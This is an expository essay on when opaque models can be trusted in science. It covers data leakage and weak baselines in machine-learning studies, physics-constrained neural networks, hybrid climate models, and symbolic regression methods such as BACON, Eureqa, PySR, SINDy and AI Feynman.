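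A model with tuned constants can match past data despite being wrong, because its errors can offset one another. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl compared models that all reproduced the warming of the twentieth century. Their sensitivity, or how much they warm in response to extra heating, differed by a factor of two or three. The more sensitive models fitted the record because they assumed less heating, mostly by including more cooling from particles in the air. Suppose one model warms by 0.4 degrees per unit of heating and assumes 2 units of past heating, while another warms by 0.8 degrees per unit and assumes 1 unit. Both give 0.8 degrees of past warming, but with 4 units of future heating they give 1.6 and 3.2 degrees.

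This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks written equations make a whole model understandable. But it is also a problem for those who would trust a model on its record, since both models had good records and at least one was wrong.

Duede denies that simulations are opaque in the way networks are. The argument, much like Scorzato's, is that people know the equations and the method of solving them. This knowledge is a good reason to believe that a simulation has solved its equations, but it helps less when the simulation disagrees with an observation and nobody can find out why.

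### Black-hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe such a case. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to act like a single Earth-sized dish with most of its surface missing. Very different images fit its sparse data, so the collaboration runs several imaging programs with different assumptions and many settings, and accepts only the features they agree on. The programs favoured a ring for both black holes the collaboration has imaged, one in the galaxy M87 and the other, Sagittarius A*, at the centre of our own galaxy. The bright spots on the ring moved when researchers changed the program or its settings, so the collaboration treats them as artefacts.

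The collaboration's official images have not used machine learning. Doboszewski and Elder found the most worrying opacity in the physics simulations of hot gas around Sagittarius A*, which the collaboration needs to interpret the image. The collaboration compared the simulations with eleven observed properties, and none of the standard ones matched all eleven. Six variants did at first, but each failed at least one test when researchers ran them for longer. Although people had written every equation in these simulations, the collaboration could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the numerical method was at fault.

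Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can rely on an opaque method without examining its inner workings if the methods around it are good enough. On their account, the training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable cases, and researchers must keep track of the biases their own choices introduce. They must also test the method on cases where other methods have already given answers. If they want to use it beyond those cases, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

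A search for asteroids in old images from the Hubble Space Telescope comes close to the ideal. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used their classifications to train a network. The network then searched the whole archive and proposed 2,487 more trails. Scientists checked them all and confirmed 1,701, so the nearly one-third that failed did little harm.

A neural network learned to estimate the density of matter in the universe to within 10 percent from a single simulated galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation program because its training data had covered too few possibilities. The network was opaque, so nobody could easily say what it had learned.

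PRIMO, a learning method that produced a sharper image of M87's black hole, is a harder case. It learned from 30,720 snapshots from physics simulations and assumed a black hole mass derived partly from the 2019 image, so agreement between the two images is weak support for either. Doboszewski and Elder advise against drawing conclusions from details finer than the telescope can resolve, because no independent method can check them.

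Their conditions suit the telescope's immediate problem, a backlog of observations. The collaboration did not publish its image from the 2021 observations until 2025. A fast network could process repeated observations of a known target while slower programs checked some of the results. For unfamiliar cases, the network would need an independent method beside it, and much of the confidence would come from agreement between the two. The collaboration has not yet worked this way.

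### When the record itself is wrong

This defence depends on accurate records, and many published records overstate how well the models perform. A common cause is data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a misleading relationship between a model's inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship is absent in new cases, so the model scores better in testing than it will in use.

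An invented example shows how easily this happens. A researcher has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 genetic markers unrelated to the illness. By luck alone, the best-fitting marker will typically match the diagnosis in about 38 of the 50 patients. The researcher picks that marker and only then divides the patients into 25 for training and 25 for testing. The marker will be right for about 19 of the test patients, an accuracy of 76 percent, but for only half of new patients. If the researcher had chosen the marker using the training half alone, its test accuracy would have been about 50 percent, no better than chance.

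Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Some researchers use no separate test set, or have the same record in both the training and test sets. Others fill in missing values using both sets together. One study predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Another tested on new images of patients whose other images were in the training data, although its claim was about new patients. In a study that claims to predict the future, the test set may contain data older than the training data. A test set may also leave out borderline cases.

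Their survey collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which identified 294 affected papers. A 2022 preprint of the survey gave 329. The total depends on what a reviewer counts. For example, the preprint listed all 62 papers in a review of radiology as affected, but the pair's later list includes only 16 of them. That list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These numbers come only from fields where somebody looked, so they do not give an error rate for science as a whole. Within those fields, the rate varied from 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Normal Tech's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total of about 650 a vast underestimate.

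Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predicted civil wars. Four papers in leading journals had reported that complex learned models did much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical formula. All four had leakage, and after correction the complex models were not substantially better. Readers of the papers could not have found the errors without examining the data and the code.

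A model can also seem better than it is when it is compared with a weak competitor. Suppose a conventional simulation of a flow on a fine two-dimensional grid takes 80 seconds, and a network gives a slightly less accurate answer in 10. The network is eight times faster than that simulation, but a coarser simulation might be just as fast. Halving the grid's resolution in both directions often allows time steps twice as long, which cuts the work by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The simulation then also takes 10 seconds, and if it is as accurate as the network, the network has no advantage.

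In a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim looked for unfair comparisons between neural networks and conventional methods. They required a comparison to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against an efficient conventional method. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method at solving equations related to fluids, 60 (79 percent) used a weak baseline, meaning they failed at least one of these requirements. Those 60 papers had not shown that their networks were faster than a good conventional method, though the networks may have been. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers seldom report negative results.

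Both audits describe work published before mid-2024. In May of that year, a group of 19 researchers led by Kapoor and Narayanan published a list of 32 recommended practices, as Lyon (2024) reported in *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*. Kapoor and Narayanan say, however, that their own earlier form for detecting leakage cannot stop anyone from making false claims, and that outsiders can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis.

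### How defenders answer the audits

Defenders can reply that these are failures of testing and have little to do with opacity. Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage also inflates the scores of logistic regression, whose coefficients are all visible. A reliabilist also doesn't have to believe a published score, since the relevant evidence includes how researchers collected and divided their data and whether others have replicated the result.

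Prediction contests provide a better test. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an impartial third party keeps the test data until the end, which removes the usual opportunity for leakage. AlphaFold 2 became known through such a contest. Weather forecasters can similarly score a model against weather that occurs after it makes its forecast. Records like these deserve much more weight than a score calculated from data the researchers already had.

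The reply is largely right, but it understates how much reading a model can help. Anyone who read a rule that predicted high blood pressure from blood-pressure pills would notice the mistake immediately, while the same mistake inside a large network could go unseen for years. But reading does not expose every kind of leakage. If the same patients are in both the training and test sets, the rules may look sensible, and only someone who checks the list of patients will find the error.

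## The case for building known physics into learned models

Scientists who fit a network to data usually know something about the system already. Meteorologists, for instance, can write down equations for how air moves around the globe, but not for the combined effect of clouds too small for their model's grid. People who take the middle position want to keep the laws they know and learn only the rest. This should leave less to take on trust, though how much less depends on how strictly the model enforces those laws.

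### Adding a penalty for breaking an equation

The easiest method leaves the network alone and changes the loss. The result is a physics-informed neural network. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tried it on convection, in which a pattern u moves along a line at speed β without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

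Here ∂u/∂t is how fast u changes at a fixed place, and ∂u/∂x is how steeply it varies along the line. The network takes a position x and a time t and outputs u. Since a network is just a long formula, the computer can calculate both slopes exactly and work out how far the left-hand side is from zero. The loss is then

loss = (misfit at the starting time and at the ends of the line) + λ × average of (∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x)²

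The average runs over randomly chosen points, and λ sets how much weight the equation gets. This method is attractive because the equation replaces data, so researchers can train the network with no measurements beyond the starting pattern and the conditions at the ends.

Adding a penalty for violating a physical equation does not guarantee that the trained model will obey it. Training lowers the total loss, and the lowest total it finds may include some violation of the equation, especially between the sampled points. Krishnapriyan and colleagues warn that a simulation which only approximately conserves energy can behave quite differently from the real system.

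In one test, a network had to solve the convection equation from a starting pattern of sin x, so the right answer was sin(x − βt), where β is the wave's speed. The network did well when β was small, but its error reached almost 100 percent when β was above 10. An output of zero everywhere would have an error of 100 percent. Zero satisfies the convection equation, so an output that starts as a sine wave and then fades to zero breaks the equation only while it is fading. On a problem that combined a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error was as high as 93 percent.

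The network was big enough to represent the right answer. When Krishnapriyan and colleagues started with a small β and raised it gradually during training, or trained on one short stretch of time after another, the error fell by a factor of up to 100. They concluded that the penalty had made the loss much harder to minimise. Lowering λ made training easier, but the network's solution then violated the equation. *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022) attributed the failure to a mismatch in size between the boundary term and the equation term. *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024) confirmed that the loss becomes more complicated as β rises.

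This equation has a one-line solution, so solving it doesn't require a network. The failures matter because a harder problem may have no known answer to compare with, and the user would have to judge the network's solution from the loss alone.

### Building conservation into the network

Researchers can also design a network so that it obeys a law whatever its weights are. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, did this with William Hamilton's nineteenth-century version of mechanics. It describes a system by its positions q and momenta p, and derives the motion from a single function H(q, p), which is usually the total energy:

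dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a pendulum of mass m, q is the angle θ and p is mL² times the angular velocity. The energy is

H = p²/(2mL²) + mgL(1 − cos θ)

Hamilton's rules turn this into dθ/dt = p/(mL²) and dp/dt = −mgL sin θ, which combine to give the pendulum's usual equation of motion.

A Hamiltonian neural network has a trained network in place of the formula for H. It takes q and p and outputs one number. The computer calculates the slopes of that number, and Hamilton's rules convert them into a motion. Training adjusts the weights until this motion matches the observed rates of change. Whatever the weights, H stays constant along the motion:

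dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt)

= (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The only errors in H come from the computer following the motion in small steps, and these can be made very small.

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Hamiltonian network and an ordinary one on 25 noisy simulated pendulum trajectories. The two had similar errors in predicting individual rates of change, so a standard test score would barely have distinguished them. But when the researchers used them to simulate the pendulum over time, the ordinary network's energy drifted from the correct value, while the Hamiltonian network's stayed close to it. For two bodies in orbit, the Hamiltonian network's energy error was several orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's.

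The guarantee applies to the network's own H, which may differ from the true energy. If training produced the pendulum's H with g = 8 instead of 9.8, the network would conserve this H perfectly but give a one-metre pendulum a small-swing period of 2.22 seconds instead of 2.01. Because the network's own energy never drifts, its user would also lose one of the few signs of error that anyone can spot in an opaque pendulum model.

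The built-in law may also not hold for the system. Greydanus and colleagues used measurements from a real pendulum with a little friction, and their network kept the energy roughly constant while the real pendulum was losing it. They call this a fundamental limitation and say friction would need a separate model.

The network also needs momenta, which can be hard to obtain. In a double pendulum, where one pendulum hangs from another, each momentum depends on both angles and both velocities. *Forecasting Hamiltonian dynamics without canonical coordinates* (2020) reports that a Hamiltonian network failed badly when given velocities instead of momenta, while an ordinary network followed the true motion for a short time. The Hamiltonian network failed because it was fitting a motion that obeyed Hamilton's rules but belonged to some other system.

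*Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2020) avoids this problem by training a network to learn a different function, the Lagrangian, which for a pendulum is kinetic energy minus potential energy. The motion can be computed from the Lagrangian using only positions and velocities. On a simulated double pendulum, the network's average energy error was 0.4 percent of the maximum potential energy, compared with 8 percent for an ordinary network.

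Lagrangian networks can be hard to train. A constant Lagrangian satisfies the equations of motion for every possible movement, so it predicts none. A loss that only measures how well those equations hold can't rule it out. *Learned Lagrangian Models of PDEs via Euler-Lagrange Residual Minimization* (2026) reports a related collapse on the double pendulum, which the researchers prevented by further restricting the network's design. *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) used a more stable training method and reduced error on the double pendulum by 79 percent compared with the original Lagrangian network.

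### Keeping chaotic predictions within bounds

Conservation of energy is of little use for a turbulent fluid, which gains energy from outside and loses it to friction. Such systems are often chaotic, meaning tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly. Nobody can predict their exact state far ahead, so researchers run a model for a long time and study its statistics, such as how often each wind speed occurs. A learned model runs by taking each prediction as the input for the next. Small errors can carry it into states unlike any in its training data, where its values may grow without limit and ruin the statistics.

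A method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology guarantees that the predictions of a learned model of a chaotic system stay bounded. Sunbochen Tang, Navid Azizan and Themistoklis Sapsis published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, as Chandler (2026) reported in November in *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems*. "Chaos does not mean anything can happen," Azizan said. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Dissipative Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantees* (2024), gives the construction and the proof.

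The model contains a network that proposes how fast each part of the state should change. Training also fits an energy-like function V, which is a squared distance from some central state, with the axes stretched by different amounts. The states where V is at most a constant c form an ellipsoid. The model has to satisfy one condition everywhere:

dV/dt ≤ c − V

Outside the ellipsoid, V is greater than c, so the right-hand side is negative and V must fall, which draws in any prediction that starts there. On the surface V cannot rise, so a prediction that starts inside never leaves.

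A final layer enforces the condition. It calculates how fast V would change under the network's proposed motion and, if that rate violates the condition, makes the smallest correction that satisfies it. The correction changes only the part of the motion that raises or lowers V. Suppose c is 4, V is 10, and the proposed motion would make V rise at a rate of 2. The condition requires a rate of −6 or lower, so the layer corrects the motion until V changes at a rate of exactly −6.

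The proof holds for any weights, but it shows only that the model's motion stays bounded. It does not show that the ellipsoid matches the range of the real system, or that the model's motion inside it is correct. Any larger ellipsoid would satisfy the theorem too, so the training loss penalizes volume. The method also assumes that the real system settles into a bounded region, as many systems with friction do.

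The 2024 version tested the method on three simulated systems: Edward Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, a five-variable system called Lorenz 96, and an eight-variable simplification of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts, among other things. In the five- and eight-variable systems, the network without the final layer blew up during a run of 50,000 steps, while the same network with the layer stayed bounded and reproduced the true statistics well.

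*ECO* (Goertzen, Tang and Azizan, 2025) extended the approach to whole fields, including a simulated two-dimensional turbulent flow run for 10,000 steps. One measure of the mismatch between predicted and true distributions fell from 0.63 to 0.02 for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the flow. Both papers compared their model with the same kind of network without the layer, and that network had blown up. The results show that the layer works, but not that the model beats a conventional solver or a network stabilised by other means. Neither paper used real weather or climate data.

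### Learning only what the solver leaves out

Hybrid models of the atmosphere keep more of the explicit physics. A conventional climate model has a solver for the large-scale movement of air and heat, plus hand-tuned approximate rules for clouds and other processes too small for its grid. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2024, keeps this kind of solver but replaces the approximate rules with a neural network.

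Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, divide the atmosphere into vertical columns. For each column, the network takes in the local winds, temperature, moisture, sunlight, sea surface temperature and sea ice. It outputs the rates of change that the unresolved processes should cause. The solver adds these to the rates it calculates from the equations, moves the whole atmosphere forward by a short time step, and repeats.

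Researchers had usually trained the learned part of a hybrid by itself and then inserted it into an existing model, where it often made the simulation unstable. Kochkov and colleagues wrote a differentiable solver, which let them calculate how each of the network's weights affected a forecast days later. They trained the network and solver together, first on six-hour forecasts and eventually on forecasts of up to five days.

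NeuralGCM was tested on weather from 2020, which was kept out of its training data. Its ensemble forecasts had lower errors than those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for almost all variables and times up to 15 days ahead. In a year-long simulation, the model produced 83 tropical cyclones, compared with 86 in the historical record.

The division of labour also makes some of the model's behaviour easier to interpret. Because the solver moves moisture between columns, Kochkov and colleagues could isolate the moisture that the network adds or removes within each column, and so calculate precipitation minus evaporation. They could not calculate precipitation and evaporation separately, because the network outputs only their combined effect. It is still as hard to explain why the network produces a particular output as it is for any other network.

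Long simulations were less reliable. Of 37 two-year runs, 35 finished without becoming unstable, but only 22 of 37 forty-year runs did. Those 22 followed the observed warming well when the researchers supplied the historical sea temperatures, and their local temperature errors were smaller than those of conventional models. The model responded plausibly when the researchers warmed the sea by 1 or 2 degrees, but not by 4. A correct solver did not prevent this failure, because the network had to supply the clouds and radiation for a climate outside its training data.

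Progress since then seems to have been slow. In November 2026 the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt wrote in *AI and climate modeling update* that physics-based models with successful learned components "remain a little thin on the ground" and are mostly still experimental. He says that the learned parts blow up or give nonsense more often than the conventional rules they replace, and that old climate code written in Fortran is difficult to connect to networks written in Python. He adds that this is only as far as he can tell, and invites counterexamples.

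The code problem may be easing. Schmidt cites an August 2026 preprint by Koldunov and colleagues, who used AI agents to translate a complete ocean model into JAX, the software library in which NeuralGCM's solver is written. Modellers could then train a learned component together with the ocean solver, as Kochkov and colleagues did for the atmosphere. Reliability is a harder problem, because a bound like MIT's would stop values from growing forever, but the simulation could still drift into the wrong climate within those bounds.

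Exact conservation laws leave similar room for error. According to the blog post *Physical Constraints in ML Weather Forecasting*, Beucler and colleagues built conservation into the last layers of a network for small-scale processes in climate models. This made conservation exact without reducing accuracy, while adding a penalty to the loss function made it only approximate. But a conservation law fixes a total and does little to determine how that total is distributed. If a model of 1,000 grid cells creates 500 units of heat from nothing, a correcting layer could remove half a unit from every cell or all 500 from the tropics. Both corrections balance the energy budget exactly but produce different weather.

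## The case for recovering equations from data, and how the search works

A hybrid model still contains a network that nobody can read. People who take the fourth position want a computer to search the measurements, or a trained network, for a short formula that scientists can check and use like any other explicit model. This search is usually called symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, a person picks the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the computer finds only the constants, whereas in symbolic regression the computer finds both.

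Scientists have long recovered equations from data by hand, as Cranmer (2023) points out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. Johannes Kepler found his third law by searching for patterns in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations, and the law helped Isaac Newton discover gravitation. In 1900 Max Planck fitted a formula for radiation to data without deriving it from any theory, and the formula later inspired quantum mechanics. A neural network that predicted the same numbers would probably have helped later scientists much less.

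Cranmer accepts that other kinds of learned models may be more accurate, but argues that scientists usually adopt the equation that best balances accuracy with simplicity. Specialists can also recognise the functions in a formula and connect them with existing theory. The approach works only if a short equation describes the system and a computer can find it among an enormous number of wrong ones.

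### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley began work on BACON, one of the earliest programs of this kind, in the 1970s, and developed it with Herbert Simon and Gary Bradshaw. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, list the three rules it used to relate two quantities:

- If one quantity rises as the other rises, divide the first by the second.
- If one rises as the other falls, multiply them.
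- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

The program treats each new ratio or product like a measured quantity and applies the same rules to it. Three planets are enough to show how this leads to Kepler's third law. Here D is a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is the number of years it takes to orbit the Sun.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
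|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D rises with P, so the program calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P². This last quantity varies by only about 0.1 percent, and the program proposes that it is constant.

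BACON handled more variables by changing one at a time. One of its rediscoveries was Joseph Black's law for the temperature T that two substances reach after someone mixes them:

T = (c₁M₁T₁ + c₂M₂T₂) / (c₁M₁ + c₂M₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the masses, T₁ and T₂ are the starting temperatures, and each c is the specific heat of a substance. BACON first varied only T₂ and found that T followed a straight line. It then varied T₁ and looked for laws describing how the line's slope and intercept changed, and went on to the masses in the same way.

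The substances were harder to include because "water" and "mercury" are names, not numbers. BACON gave each substance a number chosen to fit the results of mixing it with water. The same numbers also fitted the results when mercury or alcohol replaced the water, which the way they were chosen did not guarantee. They were the specific heats: 1 for water, 0.456 for ethyl alcohol and 0.0332 for mercury. So a very simple program could introduce a physically meaningful quantity that nobody had measured directly.

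Jan Zytkow's program FAHRENHEIT built on BACON by adding a search for the limits of each law. It increased a variable in ever larger steps until the law failed, then kept halving the gap to find the boundary. In one example, 5 kilograms of mercury went into 0.1 kilograms of water at 30 degrees. Black's law held if the mercury started between −18 and 142 degrees, because beyond those temperatures the water would freeze or boil. FAHRENHEIT could therefore state the range in which a law holds, which defenders of explicit models value, but only for variables that an experimenter could control.

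These programs started with well-chosen variables and clean numbers. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* suggests that this removes much of the difficulty. In the experiment, 14 people received the planetary distances and periods without being told what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Like BACON, the volunteers did not have to work out which two quantities belonged together.

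### Evolving a formula

BACON's rules can only build certain kinds of formula. A more flexible method, which John Koza popularised in the 1990s, imitates evolution. The computer stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. For example, as a frictionless one-metre pendulum swings, this quantity stays constant:

ω² − 19.6 cos θ

Here ω is the angular velocity and 19.6 is twice the acceleration due to gravity. Written as ω × ω − 19.6 × cos θ, the formula has eight nodes: a minus sign, two multiplication signs, a cosine, two copies of ω, one θ and one constant.

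The search starts with a population of random formulas and scores each one against the data. It copies the better ones with small random changes, or mutations, such as replacing a cosine with a sine or changing a constant. It also performs crossover, in which two formulas exchange branches. New formulas replace some of the old ones, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, used this method in the work behind Eureqa, a program that made symbolic regression practical for many scientists. In one run, which Schmidt and Lipson trace step by step, the target was the equation of an ellipse. The first formula was x + x − c − y, where c is a constant, and it fitted badly. After ten changes the search had reached

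(x + y − sin x) × y + c × x × x

A mutation then replaced sin x with x. The two x's in the bracket cancelled, leaving y² + cx², which is the right form. The search still had to adjust c, and it later found a shorter way to write the same formula.

Most steps improved the fit only slightly, but they made the search far more efficient than trying formulas at random. Schmidt and Lipson allowed up to 128 nodes, which they estimated gave about 10¹⁰⁸ possible formulas, not counting different values of the constants.

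### Eureqa and the double pendulum

Schmidt and Lipson's best-known test used a double pendulum, whose motion can be chaotic. They filmed a real one, extracted the angles and angular velocities, and searched for a quantity that stayed constant.

Many formulas are constant for reasons that have nothing to do with the pendulum. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ is always 1. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a formula to predict how the variables change in relation to each other. Suppose a point moves around a circle, so that x² + y² is constant. Calculus then gives

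Δx/Δy = −y/x

At x = 3 and y = 4, if y increases by 0.03, x should decrease by about 0.04, and the recorded motion shows whether it did. The formula sin²x + cos²x gives no such prediction, because its value is 1 for every x.

The search on the double pendulum took about 30 hours on 32 processor cores. It returned a list of about ten formulas, the most accurate at each of several lengths. Accuracy jumped at 32 nodes, and formulas almost twice as long were only slightly better. The formula at the jump was the pendulum's energy:

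k₁ω₁² + k₂ω₂² + k₃ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − k₄ cos θ₁ − k₅ cos θ₂

The k's were fitted numbers with no stated meaning. To interpret them, Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendulums with different masses and arm lengths, refitted the k's to each, and searched for formulas relating the k's to the masses and lengths. The results contained the number 19.6, which is twice the acceleration due to gravity in m/s². Gravity would never be recognizable in this way in the weights of a network.

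The result depended heavily on the data. When Schmidt and Lipson supplied only data from fast, chaotic motion, the search found conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true when the pendulum moves so fast that gravity hardly matters. With only slow swings, it produced small-angle approximations. It found the exact energy law when they combined the two kinds of data. The result also depended on which functions the search could use. Without sines and cosines, it described a single pendulum with a polynomial that approximates the cosine.

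Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their algorithm had found such laws without any prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, dispute this. They show that for systems with more than two variables, the published test gives every formula a perfect score. It compares the measured ratio dx/dy with this expression, calculated from the candidate formula f:

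(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx)

But the expression already contains the measured ratio, dx/dy. Factoring dx/dy out of the numerator leaves the denominator, so the result is dx/dy whatever f is. Hillar and Sommer also ran the test on Schmidt and Lipson's oscillator data, and it could not distinguish between formulas.

Since the search did find correct laws, Hillar and Sommer think it must have used a different test. The likeliest one, for a position x and its velocity v, is

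v · ∂f/∂x + dv/dt · ∂f/∂v = 0

Energy satisfies this condition because of Hamilton's equations of motion, so Hillar and Sommer conclude that the test had mechanics built into it. They first circulated their criticism in 2009, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal. *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment.

The proof about the published test is short and correct. The charge that mechanics was built in seems too strong for a single pendulum, where the condition means only that f stays constant over time, but it is more convincing for systems with several moving parts. If a spring joins two masses on a frictionless track, their total momentum is constant, yet it does not satisfy the condition when applied to one mass at a time, while energy does. A test of this kind therefore favours energy over other conserved quantities. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their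 choice of variables influenced the kind of law they got, and they picked the final formula from the list by hand.

### PySR and the choice between accuracy and length

Eureqa is a closed commercial product, and scientists now seldom use it. Cranmer wrote PySR as an open-source alternative. By default it runs 40 separate populations of 1,000 formulas each. To choose a parent, it draws 12 formulas at random from a population and usually takes the best. PySR then mutates a copy of the parent and uses it to replace the oldest formula in the population rather than the worst, which helps prevent one early successful formula from taking over. Good formulas sometimes migrate between populations.

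After many mutations and crossovers, PySR simplifies the formulas and uses a standard numerical method to tune their constants. Without this tuning, a formula with the right form could lose to a worse one because its constants were wrong. PySR simplifies only occasionally, because a redundant expression can be a step towards a useful one. For instance, x × x − x × x is zero, but changing one x to y gives x × x − x × y, which may be part of the answer.

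A longer formula can nearly always fit the data a little better, so PySR reports the best formula at each length and leaves the user to choose. One common rule is to look for the largest fall in the logarithm of the error for each added node:

score = (ln old error − ln new error) / (new length − old length)

Suppose the best formulas with 5, 7 and 11 nodes have errors of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.0009. Going from 5 to 7 nodes divides the error by 100, and the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the score is 4.6/2, or about 2.3. Going from 7 to 11 nodes scores only 0.105/4, or about 0.03. The rule therefore picks the formula with 7 nodes.

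This is a sensible way to find the jump that Schmidt and Lipson saw, but it does not show whether the last small improvement came from noise or from a weak physical effect. Accounting for Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds a century was a very small improvement of this kind. Length is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. Cranmer notes that a function that particle physicists use every day may look very strange to someone who studies fluids, and PySR lets users set their own complexity score for each function.

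PySR recovered seven of nine historical laws in every trial but never found the other two, Planck's law and the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. Some of the data were original and some were generated with noise.

### Sparse regression

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, made the search much easier by restricting it. Their method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), starts with a fixed list of candidate terms and assumes that only a few of them belong in the equation. This is sparse regression. Its basic equation is

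dX/dt = Θ(X) Ξ

X is a table of measurements, with a row for each moment and a column for each variable. The left-hand side contains the rates of change, which usually have to come from the same measurements. Θ(X) is a wider table, calculated from the measurements, with a column for every candidate term, such as x, x² or sin x. Ξ contains the unknown coefficients, most of which should be zero.

Ordinary least squares, which minimises the total squared error, would give almost every term a nonzero coefficient, because each can fit a little of the noise. SINDy therefore sets every coefficient below a chosen threshold to zero and refits the remaining terms. It repeats both steps until no more terms are removed.

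Take a weight on a spring with some friction, where x is the position and v the velocity. Suppose the true equations are dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −2x − 0.3v, the candidate terms are 1, x, v, x², xv and v², and the threshold is 0.1. With noisy data, the first fit for dv/dt might be

0.02 − 1.93x − 0.33v + 0.12x² − 0.04xv + 0.06v²

Three of the false terms are below the threshold and disappear, but 0.12x² survives. The second fit, with only three terms left, might be

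−1.98x − 0.31v + 0.03x²

Now the x² term is too small as well, and the third fit gives

−2.00x − 0.30v

The remaining coefficients have moved toward their true values because they no longer compensate for false terms. A physicist can read the first as the spring's stiffness and the second as friction, both divided by the mass.

The threshold can also remove a real term. If the friction coefficient were 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 would delete it, and the weight in the model would oscillate forever. The choice of units can also determine whether a term is removed. A real term of 5x² with x in metres becomes 0.05x² with x in centimetres, while the coefficients of x and v stay the same. Users can avoid this dependence on units by putting all the columns on a common scale before they apply the threshold.

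SINDy is fast because the unknown coefficients only multiply fixed terms, so the computer can solve for them directly without evolving candidate equations. Brunton and colleagues tested it on oscillators, on the swirls behind an obstacle in a flowing fluid, and on Lorenz's model of convection, whose equations suit the method very well. With three variables and products of up to five factors, each of Lorenz's three equations has 56 candidate terms. That makes 168 coefficients in all, of which the true equations need only seven.

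However, SINDy cannot find a term that is missing from its list. A pendulum's equation contains sin θ, and a list of powers would at best give an approximation such as θ − θ³/6, which gets worse as the swing gets wider. A longer list makes an omission less likely but needs more data. The number of terms also grows quickly. For ten variables, products of up to five factors already give 3,003 terms.

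### AI Feynman: dividing the problem

*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) automates several methods that physicists often use to simplify a problem before they try to solve it. One is to split a formula into independent parts, which leaves far fewer strings of symbols to try. As a rough count, ten symbols can form a trillion strings of length twelve, but only two million need to be tried if the formula splits into two independent parts of six symbols each.

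Checking the units is one way to simplify. Suppose a pendulum's period T might depend on its length L, its mass m, the acceleration due to gravity g, and the widest angle θ. The period is in seconds, and the only way to get seconds from the other quantities is √(L/g). Mass cannot appear, because nothing else in the list could cancel its kilograms. The formula must therefore be

T = √(L/g) × h(θ)

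The search now has to find a function of one variable instead of four. For small swings h is 2π, and for wider swings it grows according to the series for the pendulum's period.

Symmetry can remove variables too. The gravitational force between two bodies does not change if both move the same distance in the same direction, so the search can replace their two positions with the difference between them. To detect this symmetry, the program needs to compare the force before and after many such shifts, but a table of measurements rarely contains the exact positions required. AI Feynman therefore first trains a neural network on the table and uses it to estimate the missing values.

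The same network can show that a formula is separable, meaning that it is a sum or product of parts with no variables in common. In Newton's law of gravity, doubling one mass doubles the force at every distance. The masses and the distance therefore belong to separate parts, and the program can search for each part on its own. It repeats all these steps on each part until the parts are simple enough to find by fitting a polynomial or trying short formulas one by one.

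These searches use the network only as a temporary aid. Nobody has to understand or trust it, because anyone can test the final formula against the original data.

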